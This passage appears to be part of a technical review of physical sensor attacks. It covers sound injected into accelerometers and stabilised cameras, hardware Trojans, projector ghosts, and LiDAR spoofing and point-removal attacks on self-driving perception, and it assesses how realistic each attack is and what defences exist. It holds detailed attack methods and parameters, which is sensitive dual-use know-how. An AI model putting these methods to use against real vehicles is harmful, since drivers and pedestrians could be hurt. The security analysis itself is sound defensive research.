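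Leaving out the sensor's side effects can also make a simulation understate an attack. Suppose a laser in one corner of the image makes the camera cut its exposure to a quarter. If the camera's output is proportional to the light it collects, a pedestrian elsewhere in the image drops from a brightness of 120 to 30 and may become too dark to detect. A simulation that only pastes in a bright spot leaves the pedestrian at 120 and doesn't reproduce this failure. Because exposure control can make a real attack weaker or stronger than the simulated one, a researcher can't correct for its absence by simply lowering the reported success rate.

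In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to August 2026 on robots and vehicles controlled by large AI models. Of the 58 attacks they recorded, 29 involved perception or sensors, which tied for the most common of the twelve points of entry they considered. They judge real-world validation of these attacks to be weaker than digital evaluation. They note that a physical attack has to work despite changes in viewing angle, distance and lighting, objects blocking the view, the robot's own motion and automatic exposure.

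Liu and colleagues find a similar problem with attacks that use words. They conclude that counting a model's agreement to a harmful instruction as physical success, as researchers often do, systematically overestimates the risk. The robot may lack the skill to carry out the instruction, or its collision limits may prevent the movement.

Tests on single images can underestimate the effect of an attack. If a false reading moves a robot's arm slightly off course, the camera on its gripper sees the next scene from the wrong place, and the next movement may be worse. A change that barely affects one image can therefore end in a collision several seconds later. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how far the robot strays from its path, whether it collides with anything and what state it leaves its surroundings in. A closed-loop simulator can measure all of these.

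## Injecting physical signals into real sensors on the bench

In a bench test, researchers put a real sensor on a laboratory table, aim sound, light or radio waves at it and record its output without editing the data. If the readings change whenever the signal is on, the signal caused the change. The result includes the effects of the sensor's springs, lens, amplifier and converter, which a simulation has to model and may get wrong.

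Bench tests also reveal weaknesses missing from data sheets. Xiao and colleagues point out that manufacturers mostly test accuracy with the kind of signal the sensor is meant to measure, so they may never learn how an accelerometer responds to a loud tone. Bench tests can also show that an attack is unlikely to work. Tiny motion sensors contain conducting parts that might pick up radio waves, but radio interference rarely affects these sensors, probably because the parts are only micrometres across.

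An attacker can gain three levels of control over a sensor's readings. At the lowest, the attacker disturbs the readings but can't choose how they change. At the next, the attacker biases them, shifting them steadily in one direction. At the highest, the attacker chooses the waveform that the sensor outputs. A disturbance may be enough to add steps to a step counter, but steering a machine requires at least a bias.

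### Sound and accelerometers

Researchers knew before 2017 that sound could disable gyroscopes. Trippel and colleagues wanted to know whether it could also make an accelerometer output chosen values. They tested 40 chips, two each of 20 models from five manufacturers, in a soundproofed chamber. The loudspeaker hung 10 centimetres above the chip so that its vibrations couldn't travel through the table. The team played a series of pure tones, took 256 readings at each and compared them with readings taken in silence. They counted a model as affected if the spread or the average of its readings changed by at least 0.1 g.

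A tone at the natural frequency of the chip's springs makes the tiny mass inside swing widely. The effect on the sensor's output depends on the chip's electronics.

| Effect of the tone | Models affected | Weak part | How long a chosen waveform lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings fluctuate | 15 of 20 | Filter | 1–2 seconds on digital chips, tens of seconds on analogue ones |
| Average reading shifts | 13 of 20 | Amplifier | Indefinitely |

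To test for the highest grade of control, the team tried to make the chips output a trace in the shape of the word "WALNUT". On chips with weak filters, they used an attack they call output biasing, in which aliasing turns the fluctuation into a steady offset, and varied the sound to draw the letters. Control didn't last long on the digital chips, because they sample at slightly irregular intervals and the sound and the sampling soon fell out of sync. On chips with weak amplifiers, they used an attack they call output control, in which the sound saturates the amplifier unevenly and shifts the average before sampling. The timing of the samples then doesn't matter, so the attacker can keep control for as long as the sound plays.

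The study's best-known figures, 75% of models vulnerable to output biasing and 65% to output control, are based on how the sensors responded to plain tones. A model counts towards the 65% if its average reading moved by 0.1 g, which is only a bias. The team then tried the word on the affected chips and showed the results for six of them.

The percentages also give every model equal weight. Of the five models whose typical use the study lists simply as "automotive", three didn't respond to any tone and the other two gave false readings of at most 0.15 g, compared with a maximum of 7.9 g across all models. However, a model used in car alarms and hill-start systems gave false readings of up to 1.3 g, so the study doesn't show that accelerometers in cars are safe.

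An attacker who studies a duplicate needs the target to behave like it. The two chips of each model behaved alike, which favors the attacker, but two chips can't show how much a model varies across years of production. Installation can also change a sensor's response. Xiao and colleagues learned from developers that a vibration sensor's position on a circuit board can expose it to resonances of the whole board.

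Outside the laboratory, an attacker using output biasing also can't see when the sensor takes its samples. Trippel and colleagues acknowledge that matching the sound to those samples by hand requires feedback from the sensor under attack. *Injected and Delivered* criticised them for relying on that feedback. Its own attacks on finished devices still support the main finding of the 2017 study, though not the method that study used for every chip.

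Besides the Fitbit, Trippel and colleagues attacked a phone app that steers a toy car according to the phone's tilt. They played a music file through the phone's own speaker, and the sound changed the phone's accelerometer readings enough to control the car. The attacker doesn't have to aim anything, but has to get the victim to play the file.

The team also found a simple defence against output biasing. If the software samples at random intervals, the fluctuation no longer turns into a steady offset. Random sampling can't undo a shift that happened in the amplifier, so it doesn't stop output control.

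### Sound and blurred images

*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used the same weakness to attack a camera. Many cameras contain motion sensors whose readings a stabiliser uses to counteract shaking. False readings make the stabiliser blur the picture instead. The blur may make an object detector miss an object (a hiding attack), report one that isn't there (a creating attack) or give one the wrong label (an altering attack).

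An ordinary digital attack can change every pixel separately. Ji and colleagues searched over only four numbers: the false acceleration along three axes and the false rotation about the direction in which the camera points. They treated the detector as a black box and used its confidence scores to decide which false motion to try next. A formula converted each motion into blur. For a sideways acceleration a, the length of the blur in pixels is

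L = f · a · T² / (2u)

where f is the lens's focal length in pixels, T the exposure time and u the distance to the object. A rotation rate ω turns the image through an angle of ωT.

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, the exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second and a car is 10 metres away. A false sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², or about 1 g, smears the car by only 0.2 pixels. A false rotation of 57° a second smears a point 500 pixels from the centre of the image by 10 pixels. Producing 10 pixels of blur from sideways acceleration alone would take about 50 g, far beyond the range of a ±2 g accelerometer. The success of a simulated attack therefore depends heavily on how much false motion the search allows, so Ji and colleagues limit both acceleration and rotation. Their formula also assumes that the stabiliser fully corrects for any motion the sensors report, but a real stabiliser can move its lens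 only a limited distance.

For the simulated tests, the researchers applied the formula to 400 images from two public driving datasets and ran five detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo driving software, on the results. For the hardware tests, they used sound to attack a stabilised phone camera on a moving vehicle in four typical road scenes, then ran detectors on the images it took.

| Attack | Success with simulated blur | Success with a real phone camera |
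|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 100% | 98.3% |
| Creating an object | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Altering an object's label | 95.1% | 43.1% |

Hiding worked almost as well on hardware as in simulation, while the other two attacks were about half as successful. A likely reason is that almost any heavy blur can hide a car, but creating a false one takes a particular blur in a particular part of the image. Small errors in the injected motion would then ruin an attempt to create a car but barely affect an attempt to hide one. The table also compares tests on different images, which may account for some of the drop.

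The simulated figure for creating objects also depends on a generous definition of success. An attempt counted as successful if the detector reported any of six kinds of road object, such as a person, a car or a stop sign. When the researchers tried to create one particular kind, the average success rate fell to between 17% and 46%, depending on the detector and the dataset. False stop signs were the hardest to create, with a success rate as low as 0.5%.

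Ji and colleagues showed that sound can blur a phone camera's images and mislead a detector, even on a moving vehicle, but no car braked or steered in response to the images. In the robot-arm trials of *Phantom Menace*, ultrasound blur did more harm on hardware than in simulation, so simulations may either overstate or understate the harm from blur.

Some later attacks need less precise control over the injected signal. According to Xiao and colleagues, these attacks use the distortion from a sensor attack to trigger an adversarial patch or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour planted in the model beforehand. The signal only has to produce a recognisable distortion, but the attacker also needs access to the scene or to the model's training.

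### Measuring an injection

In their 2020 survey, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted that researchers had publicly demonstrated out-of-band attacks only in laboratories. Most had judged success by whether the system did what the attacker wanted, which makes it hard to compare sensors or measure how much a filter helped.

Giechaskiel and colleagues had proposed a measure in 2019 as part of the framework that distinguishes existential, selective and universal injection. It starts from the fact that a sensor's readings are slightly wrong even without an attack. Let Q be the largest rounding error, and let N⁻¹(p) be the level that noise stays within a fraction p of the time. A system is secure against disturbance at level ε if, for every signal whose peak voltage is at most V,

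Pr[ E ≥ Q + N⁻¹((1 + ε)/2) ] ≤ (1 + ε)/2

Here E is the difference between the sensor's true analogue value and its reading. If ε = 0.5, then (1 + ε)/2 is 0.75, and noise alone exceeds N⁻¹(0.75) a quarter of the time. The system is secure at 0.5 if no permitted signal can push the error past the sum of N⁻¹(0.75) and the rounding error more than three quarters of the time.

A system that is secure at one value of ε is also secure at every higher value, so each system has a critical threshold above which it is secure. A lower threshold means better protection. The researchers measured a threshold of 0.892 for a smartphone's microphone input, meaning that the attack pushed about 95% of the samples past a level that noise alone would exceed about 5% of the time.

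When the attacker chooses a target waveform, the score measures how closely the output matches it. A score near 1 means that the output differs from the target by no more than noise would explain. The phone scored 0.56 for a pure tone, so the injected tone was recognisable but inaccurate. A perfect injection would have put 72% of the samples within a given distance of the target, but about 28% came that close. With a different carrier, the high-frequency signal that carries the tone into the circuit, the output was more distorted and the score fell to 0.31.

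A tester can use these definitions to compare the thresholds of two circuit boards at a fixed voltage, or of one board before and after adding shielding. The tester can also fix the security level and find the lowest voltage at which an attack succeeds. The framework gives a rough way to allow for distance, since a radio transmitter needs four times the power to have the same effect from twice as far away. An attack that needs 1 watt at 1 metre would need 100 watts at 10 metres.

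The definitions cover every signal up to the voltage limit, but a tester can try only some of them. A successful injection proves that the system is vulnerable, while a failed one rules out only the signals tested. The procedure for scoring waveforms also removes any constant offset and rescales the output before comparing it with the target. This suits a microphone, where the shape of the sound matters most. An attack on an accelerometer may consist entirely of a constant offset, so a tester would have to keep the offset in the comparison.

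The phone experiment also indicated that speech recognition can tolerate distortion that a strict comparison of waveforms would penalise. The researchers injected six spoken commands, such as one to turn on the flashlight, using 26 carriers. The phone recognised the wake phrase "OK Google" in all ten attempts with every carrier, and carried out the full commands with 23 of them, including the carrier that had badly distorted the tone.

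Giechaskiel and colleagues sent all these signals by wire, through the phone's headphone socket. The experiment therefore shows how the phone responds to a signal already in its circuit, but not whether a transmitter across a room could put one there.

### Knowledge, range, cost and size

Xiao and colleagues scored the practicality of published attacks on four criteria: whether the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the particular sensor; the longest range demonstrated, from 10 centimetres or less to over 10 metres; the cost of the equipment, from over $10,000 to under $100; and the size of the equipment, from a fixed installation to a hand-held device.

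| Attack | Knowledge of the sensor | Longest range | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | Little or none | About 20 m | Mostly cheap and portable, less so at long range |
| Sound on motion sensors | Resonant frequency | 7.7 m | Usually needs an amplifier, which makes it hard to carry |
| Bright laser on optical sensors | Little or none | Over 10 m | Can be cheap and hand-held, but long range often needs a fixed mount |
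| Radio waves through the air | Frequencies the circuit picks up | Mostly 10 cm or less | Often over $10,000 and mostly fixed |
| Interference through a power cable | Frequencies the circuit picks up | Over 10 m | From hand-held to fixed |

Radio attacks through the air score badly because the signal weakens quickly and often has to line up with one small part of the circuit. One such attack worked from more than 10 metres, but its equipment cost over $10,000 and needed a fixed installation.

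The best scores within a row may come from different experiments, so combining them can be misleading. For example, the team that attacked a microphone from 20 metres may not have used another team's hand-held device. The scores also leave out the attack success rate, and the knowledge score covers knowledge of the sensor but not of the model that processes its data.

Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour the attack, which can exaggerate how practical it is. A team may assume that the attacker has an identical device to study, a clear line to the target and as much time as necessary. But the equipment scores may make some attacks look less practical than they are, because researchers often use laboratory signal generators that can do far more than the attack needs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a smartphone could replace these generators in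 some acoustic attacks.

### A sensor altered before use

An attack that works very reliably on real hardware can still depend on an assumption that is hard to satisfy. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker altered the sensor before its owner installed it, or during later maintenance. Someone at a factory or repair shop adds or changes a few small analogue components, creating a hardware Trojan. The sensor then works normally until the attacker sends it a particular physical signal, such as a sound or a laser beam.

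The trigger can make the sensor report a fixed false value, follow a changing signal that the attacker controls, or stop working permanently. A fixed false value can remain after the trigger ends, until someone resets or replaces the sensor, whereas the false readings in an ordinary injection attack usually last only as long as the signal. The Trojan can also make a sensor vulnerable even if it resists all known injection attacks.

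Wang and colleagues built such Trojans into 14 sensors that use six physical principles. The trigger worked more than 95% of the time on average. Before activation, the altered sensors' behaviour was over 97% similar to that of normal ones, and the Trojans with separate detection circuits never activated by accident.

The 95% is the probability that the trigger works on a sensor that already contains a Trojan. To estimate the probability that the whole attack succeeds, one would multiply this by the probability that the attacker can alter a sensor, get it past inspection and have it end up in the intended target. If that second probability were 1 in 1,000, the attack would succeed in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts, however reliable the trigger. It could be far higher for an attacker inside a particular customer's supply chain, but the bench results don't help to estimate it.

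It would also be misleading to compare the 95% with the 65% that Trippel and colleagues report for output control. The 65% is the share of ordinary sensor models with an unintended weakness. Wang and colleagues added the weakness themselves, so the 95% measures how well they designed it.

### Aiming, movement and the rest of the product

On a bench, the researcher knows where the sensor is and can point the equipment at it, which can matter a lot. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) aimed a projector at a camera from the side, so that light bouncing between the lens elements formed a faint patch, called a ghost, elsewhere in the picture. By projecting a pattern, they could make the ghost look like a stop sign or make the camera's software misread a real object. The success rate reached 100% at short range but fell sharply with distance.

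The fall occurs because light from the projector spreads out, so fewer of its pixels reach the lens from further away. With the team's best lens, the ghost could contain a pattern of 32 by 32 projector pixels at a distance of 1 metre. The pattern's width in pixels is inversely proportional to the distance, so it shrinks to 8 by 8 pixels at 4 metres and about 3 by 3 at 10 metres, a resolution at which few objects are recognisable.

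The ghost's position also depends on where the projector is relative to the camera. If the camera is on a moving car, the ghost slides across the image unless the attacker keeps correcting the aim. Man and colleagues assume that an attacker can track and aim at the camera. Aiming is a similar problem for lasers. One laser attack on microphones worked from 25 metres, but the equipment stood on a tripod.

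Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can't keep a signal on a fast-moving target, such as a drone, might use the target's own parts, perhaps by making its motors produce the sound that disturbs its motion sensors. The attack on the toy-car app already used a phone's speaker this way, but the drone-motor version is only a proposal.

Bench tests usually involve one sensor, but many products compare readings from several. Motion sensors of different types usually have different resonant frequencies, so a tone that affects one may not affect its backup. Interference through a shared power cable, however, can reach all the sensors at once. A backup also helps little if the software relies mainly on one sensor. Xiao and colleagues describe a study in which false readings from a single sensor were enough to corrupt tilt estimates based on a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer.

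The product may also reject a false reading from its sensor. Some controllers predict what their sensors should report after each movement and raise an alarm if the readings differ too much. Voice assistants can check who is speaking. Xiao and colleagues note that commands replayed through ultrasound don't easily pass this check, even though the microphone records them and a speech recogniser may transcribe every word.

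## LiDAR spoofing from assumed patterns to moving vehicles

For several years, research on LiDAR spoofing assumed that an attacker could place false points exactly where an attack program specified, though nobody had measured this ability. When a team tested it on hardware, it worked on only one of the seven LiDAR models they compared. The same tests showed that an attacker can inject and remove far more points than earlier papers had assumed.

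### How a false pulse moves a point

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. If the reflection arrives after a time t, the distance to the surface is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the pulse travels there and back. A pulse that hits a car 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and the LiDAR records a point at that distance in the direction it fired. Thousands of these points make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surrounding surfaces.

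An attacker's device, called a spoofer, fires its own laser pulses at the LiDAR. If a false pulse is stronger than the true reflection from a car and arrives 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the LiDAR records a point 10 metres away instead of the point on the car. The false pulse can't move a point sideways, because the LiDAR takes the direction from where its own laser is pointing. To put a false point further left, the attacker has to wait until the LiDAR is scanning further left.

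A timing error of one nanosecond moves a false point by 15 centimetres. To make a point appear closer than the spoofer, an attacker must fire before the LiDAR's pulse reaches the spoofer, and so must predict when the LiDAR will fire. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces LiDAR spoofing to a 2015 attack that sent back the pulses it received, so its false points were always further away than the spoofer. In 2017, another team used a light detector to learn the LiDAR's firing pattern and fire before its pulses arrived, but could inject only about ten points.

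The number of false points depends on how fast the spoofer can fire and how wide an angle it can affect. The beam also has to stay on the LiDAR as the car moves.

### Sixty points that passed for a car

In the KITTI driving recordings, a car a few metres in front of the LiDAR returns about 2,000 points. Cao, Zhou and colleagues investigated whether a spoofer could imitate a car with far fewer points in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). Their method is called Adv-LiDAR.

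In a laboratory, researchers aimed a spoofer at a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR with 16 laser beams, and injected about 100 points across a window 8° wide. About 60 of these appeared reliably. The researchers then added the recorded false points to road data and ran the result through the perception software of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The software detected no false obstacle, even when they tried 100 angles around the car and 100 random patterns.

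The team next searched for an arrangement that would work. They started from the recorded points and varied three numbers: a rotation around the LiDAR, a shift in distance and a factor that stretched the points' heights. The search minimised

L = Σ (1 − P · O) · G

over a grid of the road as seen from above. For each cell of the grid, O is the neural network's probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, P is its confidence in the detection, and G is a weight that is largest where the attacker wants the false obstacle. An ordinary gradient search often got stuck, so the researchers started it from many positions. With 60 points, the attack created a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75% of 300 recorded frames.

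Apollo's software contributed to this success because it lost much of the height information when it flattened the point cloud into the grid. As a result, it grouped reflections from the road surface with the false points. One false obstacle built from 20 injected points ended up containing 283 points.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the attack still worked after small changes. When they reused an arrangement in the next 15 frames, about a second and a half of driving, it worked more than 75% of the time on average. When they replaced the original false points with five new recordings from the spoofer and applied the same three adjustments, the attack worked 90% of the time. This is good evidence that ordinary variation between indoor runs of the spoofer wouldn't make the attack fail.

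The spoofer never produced the optimised arrangements. The researchers recorded the points first and then moved them in software. Stretching the heights can leave a point between two laser beams, in a direction the LiDAR never measures. The road data came from a 64-beam LiDAR, while the spoofing measurements came from a 16-beam one. The researchers argued that the two share a design, but did not test the 64-beam model.

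In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made a car stop from 43 km/h within a second, a deceleration of about 1.2 g, which is more than most road cars can manage. The simulator did not model physics and moved the car exactly as the software planned, so the result shows that the software planned a stop, not how a real car would have braked. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that their results could not show how well the attack would work on a road, where an attacker would have to aim at a moving LiDAR.

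### How the assumption spread

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explained why so few points could pass for a car. Real cars can return only a few points when they are far away or mostly blocked from view. Detectors learn to recognise these cars, but may not check whether a car at that location would return so few points.

To test this, the researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI and moved them to an open space 5 to 8 metres ahead. Three detectors of different designs reported all 200 as cars, including a partly hidden one with only 38 points, and their confidence barely changed.

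An attacker can copy the points of a hidden or distant car without knowing anything about the detector. Sun and colleagues tried this digitally on about 15,000 KITTI scenes. When they added more than 60 points, all three detectors reported a car at the chosen place in over 80% of scenes. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they moved each false point to the nearest direction in which the LiDAR fires, so the points fit the sensor's geometry.

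The team had measured up to 200 reliable points within 10° on a VLP-16, but assumed that an attacker could put them wherever the attack required. Their own physical trials of chosen shapes were only preliminary. They argued that this did not weaken the threat model because Adv-LiDAR had already demonstrated such placement in the real world. But Adv-LiDAR had only measured how many points a spoofer could inject indoors and shown that an attacker could shift and shape them. It had not measured how closely a spoofer could reproduce a particular arrangement.

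Later papers adopted the 200 points as their standard threat model. Sato and colleagues call the assumed ability chosen pattern injection, in which the attacker works out a pattern of points beforehand and makes the LiDAR output it. The patterns in these papers were sometimes elaborate, but no one had shown that a spoofer could reproduce them accurately.

Sun and colleagues proposed a defence that also depended on the spoofer's limits. A real car blocks laser beams, so their software checks whether beams seem to pass through a detected car and hit something behind it. This reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%, but a spoofer that could inject enough points would leave no gaps for the software to detect.

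### Nine LiDARs on the bench

Sato and colleagues gathered nine LiDARs, three older models and six newer ones, and improved the spoofer's optics and electronics. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points at every distance they tried, from 2 to 10 metres, across a window more than 80° wide. They also made the LiDAR output recognisable letters, a car and a person.

The patterns were fairly accurate. Individual points were typically about 10 centimetres from their intended distance, and the whole pattern moved back and forth by about 35 centimetres between frames. These correspond to timing errors of about 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. An earlier team had guessed that the errors were much larger, so its simulated attacks succeeded less often than they should have.

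With this much control, an attacker can copy the full outline of a nearby car and doesn't need an optimised pattern. Sato and colleagues compare their 6,000 points with the 2,000 that such a car returns across about 15°. That comparison mixes two sensors, because the figure for the car comes from KITTI, which used a 64-beam LiDAR. A VLP-16 would record only about 1,200 points across 15°, but that limit also applies to a real car, so the conclusion still holds.

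They also conclude that lighting no longer matters much, since they could inject as many points outdoors as indoors. But they give the outdoor light level as 70 lux, about as dim as a corridor. Unless that figure is a misprint, the test is weak evidence about how the attack performs in bright sunlight.

The next table gives the results for the seven models in the main comparison. Removal is a separate attack that scatters the LiDAR's true points, and the percentage is the share of points removed within the affected window.

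| LiDAR | What prevents a chosen pattern | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Nothing | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 (80%) |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 (91%) |
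| Hesai XT32 | Coded pulses | 113 | 113 (2%) |

Attackers could inject patterns of their choice only into the VLP-16, the model used in nearly all the earlier attack papers. The VLP-32c comes from the same manufacturer and is almost as old, but it fires two lasers at once. The spoofer's beam is too wide to fake a return for only one of them, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance.

The figure of 28 points for the OS1-32 is weak evidence of its security, because the team could not get a laser to match this LiDAR's unusual wavelength. An attacker with the right laser might do much better. Each row shows the feasible set for one spoofer, so a low number can reflect the spoofing equipment as much as the LiDAR.

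### Random timing and coded pulses

Manufacturers added both protective features to newer LiDARs to stop them from interfering with each other. With timing randomisation, the LiDAR slightly varies the interval between its pulses, so an attacker can't predict the next one. If the attacker's guess is wrong by Δt, the false point lands in the wrong place by

Δd = cΔt/2

The Horizon's interval varies between about 4.0 and 4.3 microseconds. An attacker who always guesses the midpoint will be wrong by up to 150 nanoseconds, or 22.5 metres. False points still appear, but scattered along the LiDAR's laser beams.

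Sato and colleagues used simulation to test whether detectors would still report an injected car when randomisation scattered its points. They placed the car at 15 distances and counted a success if any detected object overlapped the place where the car should have been. For five detectors trained on KITTI, the success rate was between 80% and 100% without randomisation, and the average for each detector fell to between 16% and 34% with it.

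The training data mattered even more than the detector's design. When trained on the nuScenes dataset, PointPillars reported a car every time, however widely the false points were scattered. The version in Apollo did so only 10% of the time on average. The nuScenes version can recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps when a real car is mostly hidden but also makes it easy to fool with false points. This sensitivity also made it harder to fool by removing points.

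The simulation may overstate the protection because its scatter appears to be about twice what the study's own formula gives. The Helios's firing interval, for example, has a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres.

In pulse fingerprinting, the XT32 sends two pulses with a particular gap between them for each measurement, and it seems to accept a return only if the gap matches. Random pulses occasionally match, which is how the spoofer injected 113 points.

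Sato and colleagues simulated this by keeping 100 randomly chosen points of an injected car, and success fell by only 3% on average. They conclude that today's fingerprinting protects poorly against injection. But the 113 points they measured were spread across at least 34°, so if they were evenly spaced, a car 15° wide would have received at most about 50. The team also didn't make the XT32 output a recognisable car. The conclusion may be right, but it again assumes that an attacker can put the points where they are needed.

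### Making real objects disappear

A removal attack published in 2023 moved an object's points so close to the LiDAR that its software discarded them as unreliable. The attack required precise synchronisation, so it failed on all the newer LiDAR models. Sato and colleagues developed an alternative called high-frequency removal. The spoofer sends pulses at a higher rate than the LiDAR does, so that one arrives during every measurement within the attack window. This moves the true points to random distances, where they no longer form the object's shape.

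Random timing doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR fires. The Helios has a low percentage in the table mostly because its field of view is very tall. In the middle of that field, where other vehicles would be, the attack removed about the same share of points as on other models.

In an outdoor test with real cars, the attack hid five of them from Apollo's detector in all 100 frames, or about ten seconds. The researchers then simulated the attack's effect on a complete driving system. In the simulation, a car running Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, and the attack began when the two were a set distance apart. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a collision.

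| Simulated LiDAR | Attack begins at 10 m | 15 m | 18 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an attack, there were no collisions. On the XT32, the attack removed few points but still hid the stationary car from a detector in up to 32% of tests, though it never caused a crash. Sato and colleagues think the tracker kept following the car through the missed detections.

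In hardware tests, the VLP-16 was the only LiDAR compared on which an attacker could place points as precisely as earlier papers had assumed. On several of the LiDARs, though, the attacker could inject at least 30 times the 200 points those papers assumed. Precise placement also matters less than the papers implied, since an attacker who only wants to hide a car can scatter points at random.

### A passing car at 60 km/h

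None of this work involved a moving LiDAR. Earlier teams had attacked vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most about 15 metres away. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a LiDAR spoofer that aims itself, which they presented in 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. An infrared camera locates the LiDAR by detecting its laser light, and a motor turns the spoofer to follow it. It could follow a car from 110 metres, whereas cameras that looked for the LiDAR's shape had failed at 10 metres.

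The team tested it on a private road. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR past a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The spoofer was at the roadside, about 10 metres beyond the pedestrian. This helped the attacker because the spoofer and the pedestrian were in nearly the same direction from the approaching car.

They also wanted to defeat pulse fingerprinting. If T₁ is the timing error that the LiDAR tolerates and T₂ the gap between the attacker's pulses, the share of false returns that pass the check should be roughly

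min(1, T₁/T₂)

Faster pulses should therefore get through more often, but they overheat the laser and weaken it. The team's adaptive attack pauses the laser and fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden. In bench tests, it removed 96% of the points in the attack window on the XT32, which the earlier collision tests had not affected, and all of them on the Hesai AT128, another fingerprinted LiDAR. Outdoors, it hid a stationary car from the XT32's detector 98% of the time for 15 seconds.

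The next table shows how often the detectors missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The tests used ordinary high-frequency removal against the Horizon and the adaptive attack against the AT128, with a different detector for each LiDAR.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
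| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon results, the detector almost never found the pedestrian at 20 to 40 metres during the attack, though it always did without it. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car relying on this detector would probably have detected the pedestrian too late. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

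However, the 96% comes from few frames. At 60 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the LiDAR produced ten frames a second, a common rate, four runs would give about 24 frames in that distance band, and 96% would mean that the detector found the pedestrian in one of them.

The AT128 results are much weaker at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, and in the last 10 metres it did better under attack than without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their equipment, which often failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses and so didn't fire. That may be true, but the detector was too unreliable at these distances for the test to measure the attack's effect. Beyond 40 metres, where the detector worked better, the attack clearly succeeded.

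The team also injected a false wall into a VLP-32c moving at 60 km/h. On average, about 1,000 false points appeared when the wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead, but only about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. A flat wall is easy to inject into this LiDAR because the false points come in pairs at the same distance, which matters little for a flat surface. Producing the realistic pedestrian that Khan and Hasan pasted into recorded data would take finer control.

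### When software was driving

A person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests, so the tests show what the LiDAR recorded and what the detectors missed, but not what a self-driving car would have done. Sato and colleagues tested that separately, at a much lower speed, on a small autonomous vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system.

| Test | Driver | Top speed | LiDAR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
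| Hide a pedestrian | Person | 60 km/h | Horizon or AT128 | Detector misses, as above |
| Inject a wall | Person | 60 km/h | VLP-32c | About 1,000 false points at 20–30 m |
| Hide a mock car | Autoware | 5 km/h | VLP-32c | Vehicle hits the mock car |
| Inject a wall | Autoware | 15 km/h | VLP-32c | Vehicle stops and stays stopped |

Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the mock car, an SUV-sized inflatable, but under attack it drove into the inflatable. This shows a system-level effect on a real vehicle, from the laser pulse to the collision. The researchers don't report how many times they repeated either test, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they would occur.

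The low speed made aiming easier, but the attack had to last longer. At 5 km/h, the vehicle takes about five seconds to cover the last 7 metres and can stop almost immediately, so even a late detection could have prevented the collision. At 60 km/h, the attacker has to hide the object for much less time but follow a faster target.

The vehicle's equipment was also easier to attack than a newer car's. Its LiDAR had neither random timing nor fingerprinting. Autoware found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, so removing an obstacle's points was enough to hide it. Autoware didn't use a neural network for this step, so the attack didn't exploit any weakness in machine learning.

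Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to attacking self-driving cars on public roads. The removal results make that plausible for a car that relies on a similar LiDAR, but no single test combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and software control. Their system also assumes a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, because it aims only from side to side. They acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own defences, and warned several companies before publishing.

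### Countermeasures and their costs

Timing randomisation has the fewest drawbacks of the hardware defences. It prevents an attacker from injecting a chosen pattern of points, and it doesn't shorten the LiDAR's range or endanger anyone's eyes. Both of Sato's teams recommend varying the timing as much as possible, though this would not stop an attacker who only wants to remove points.

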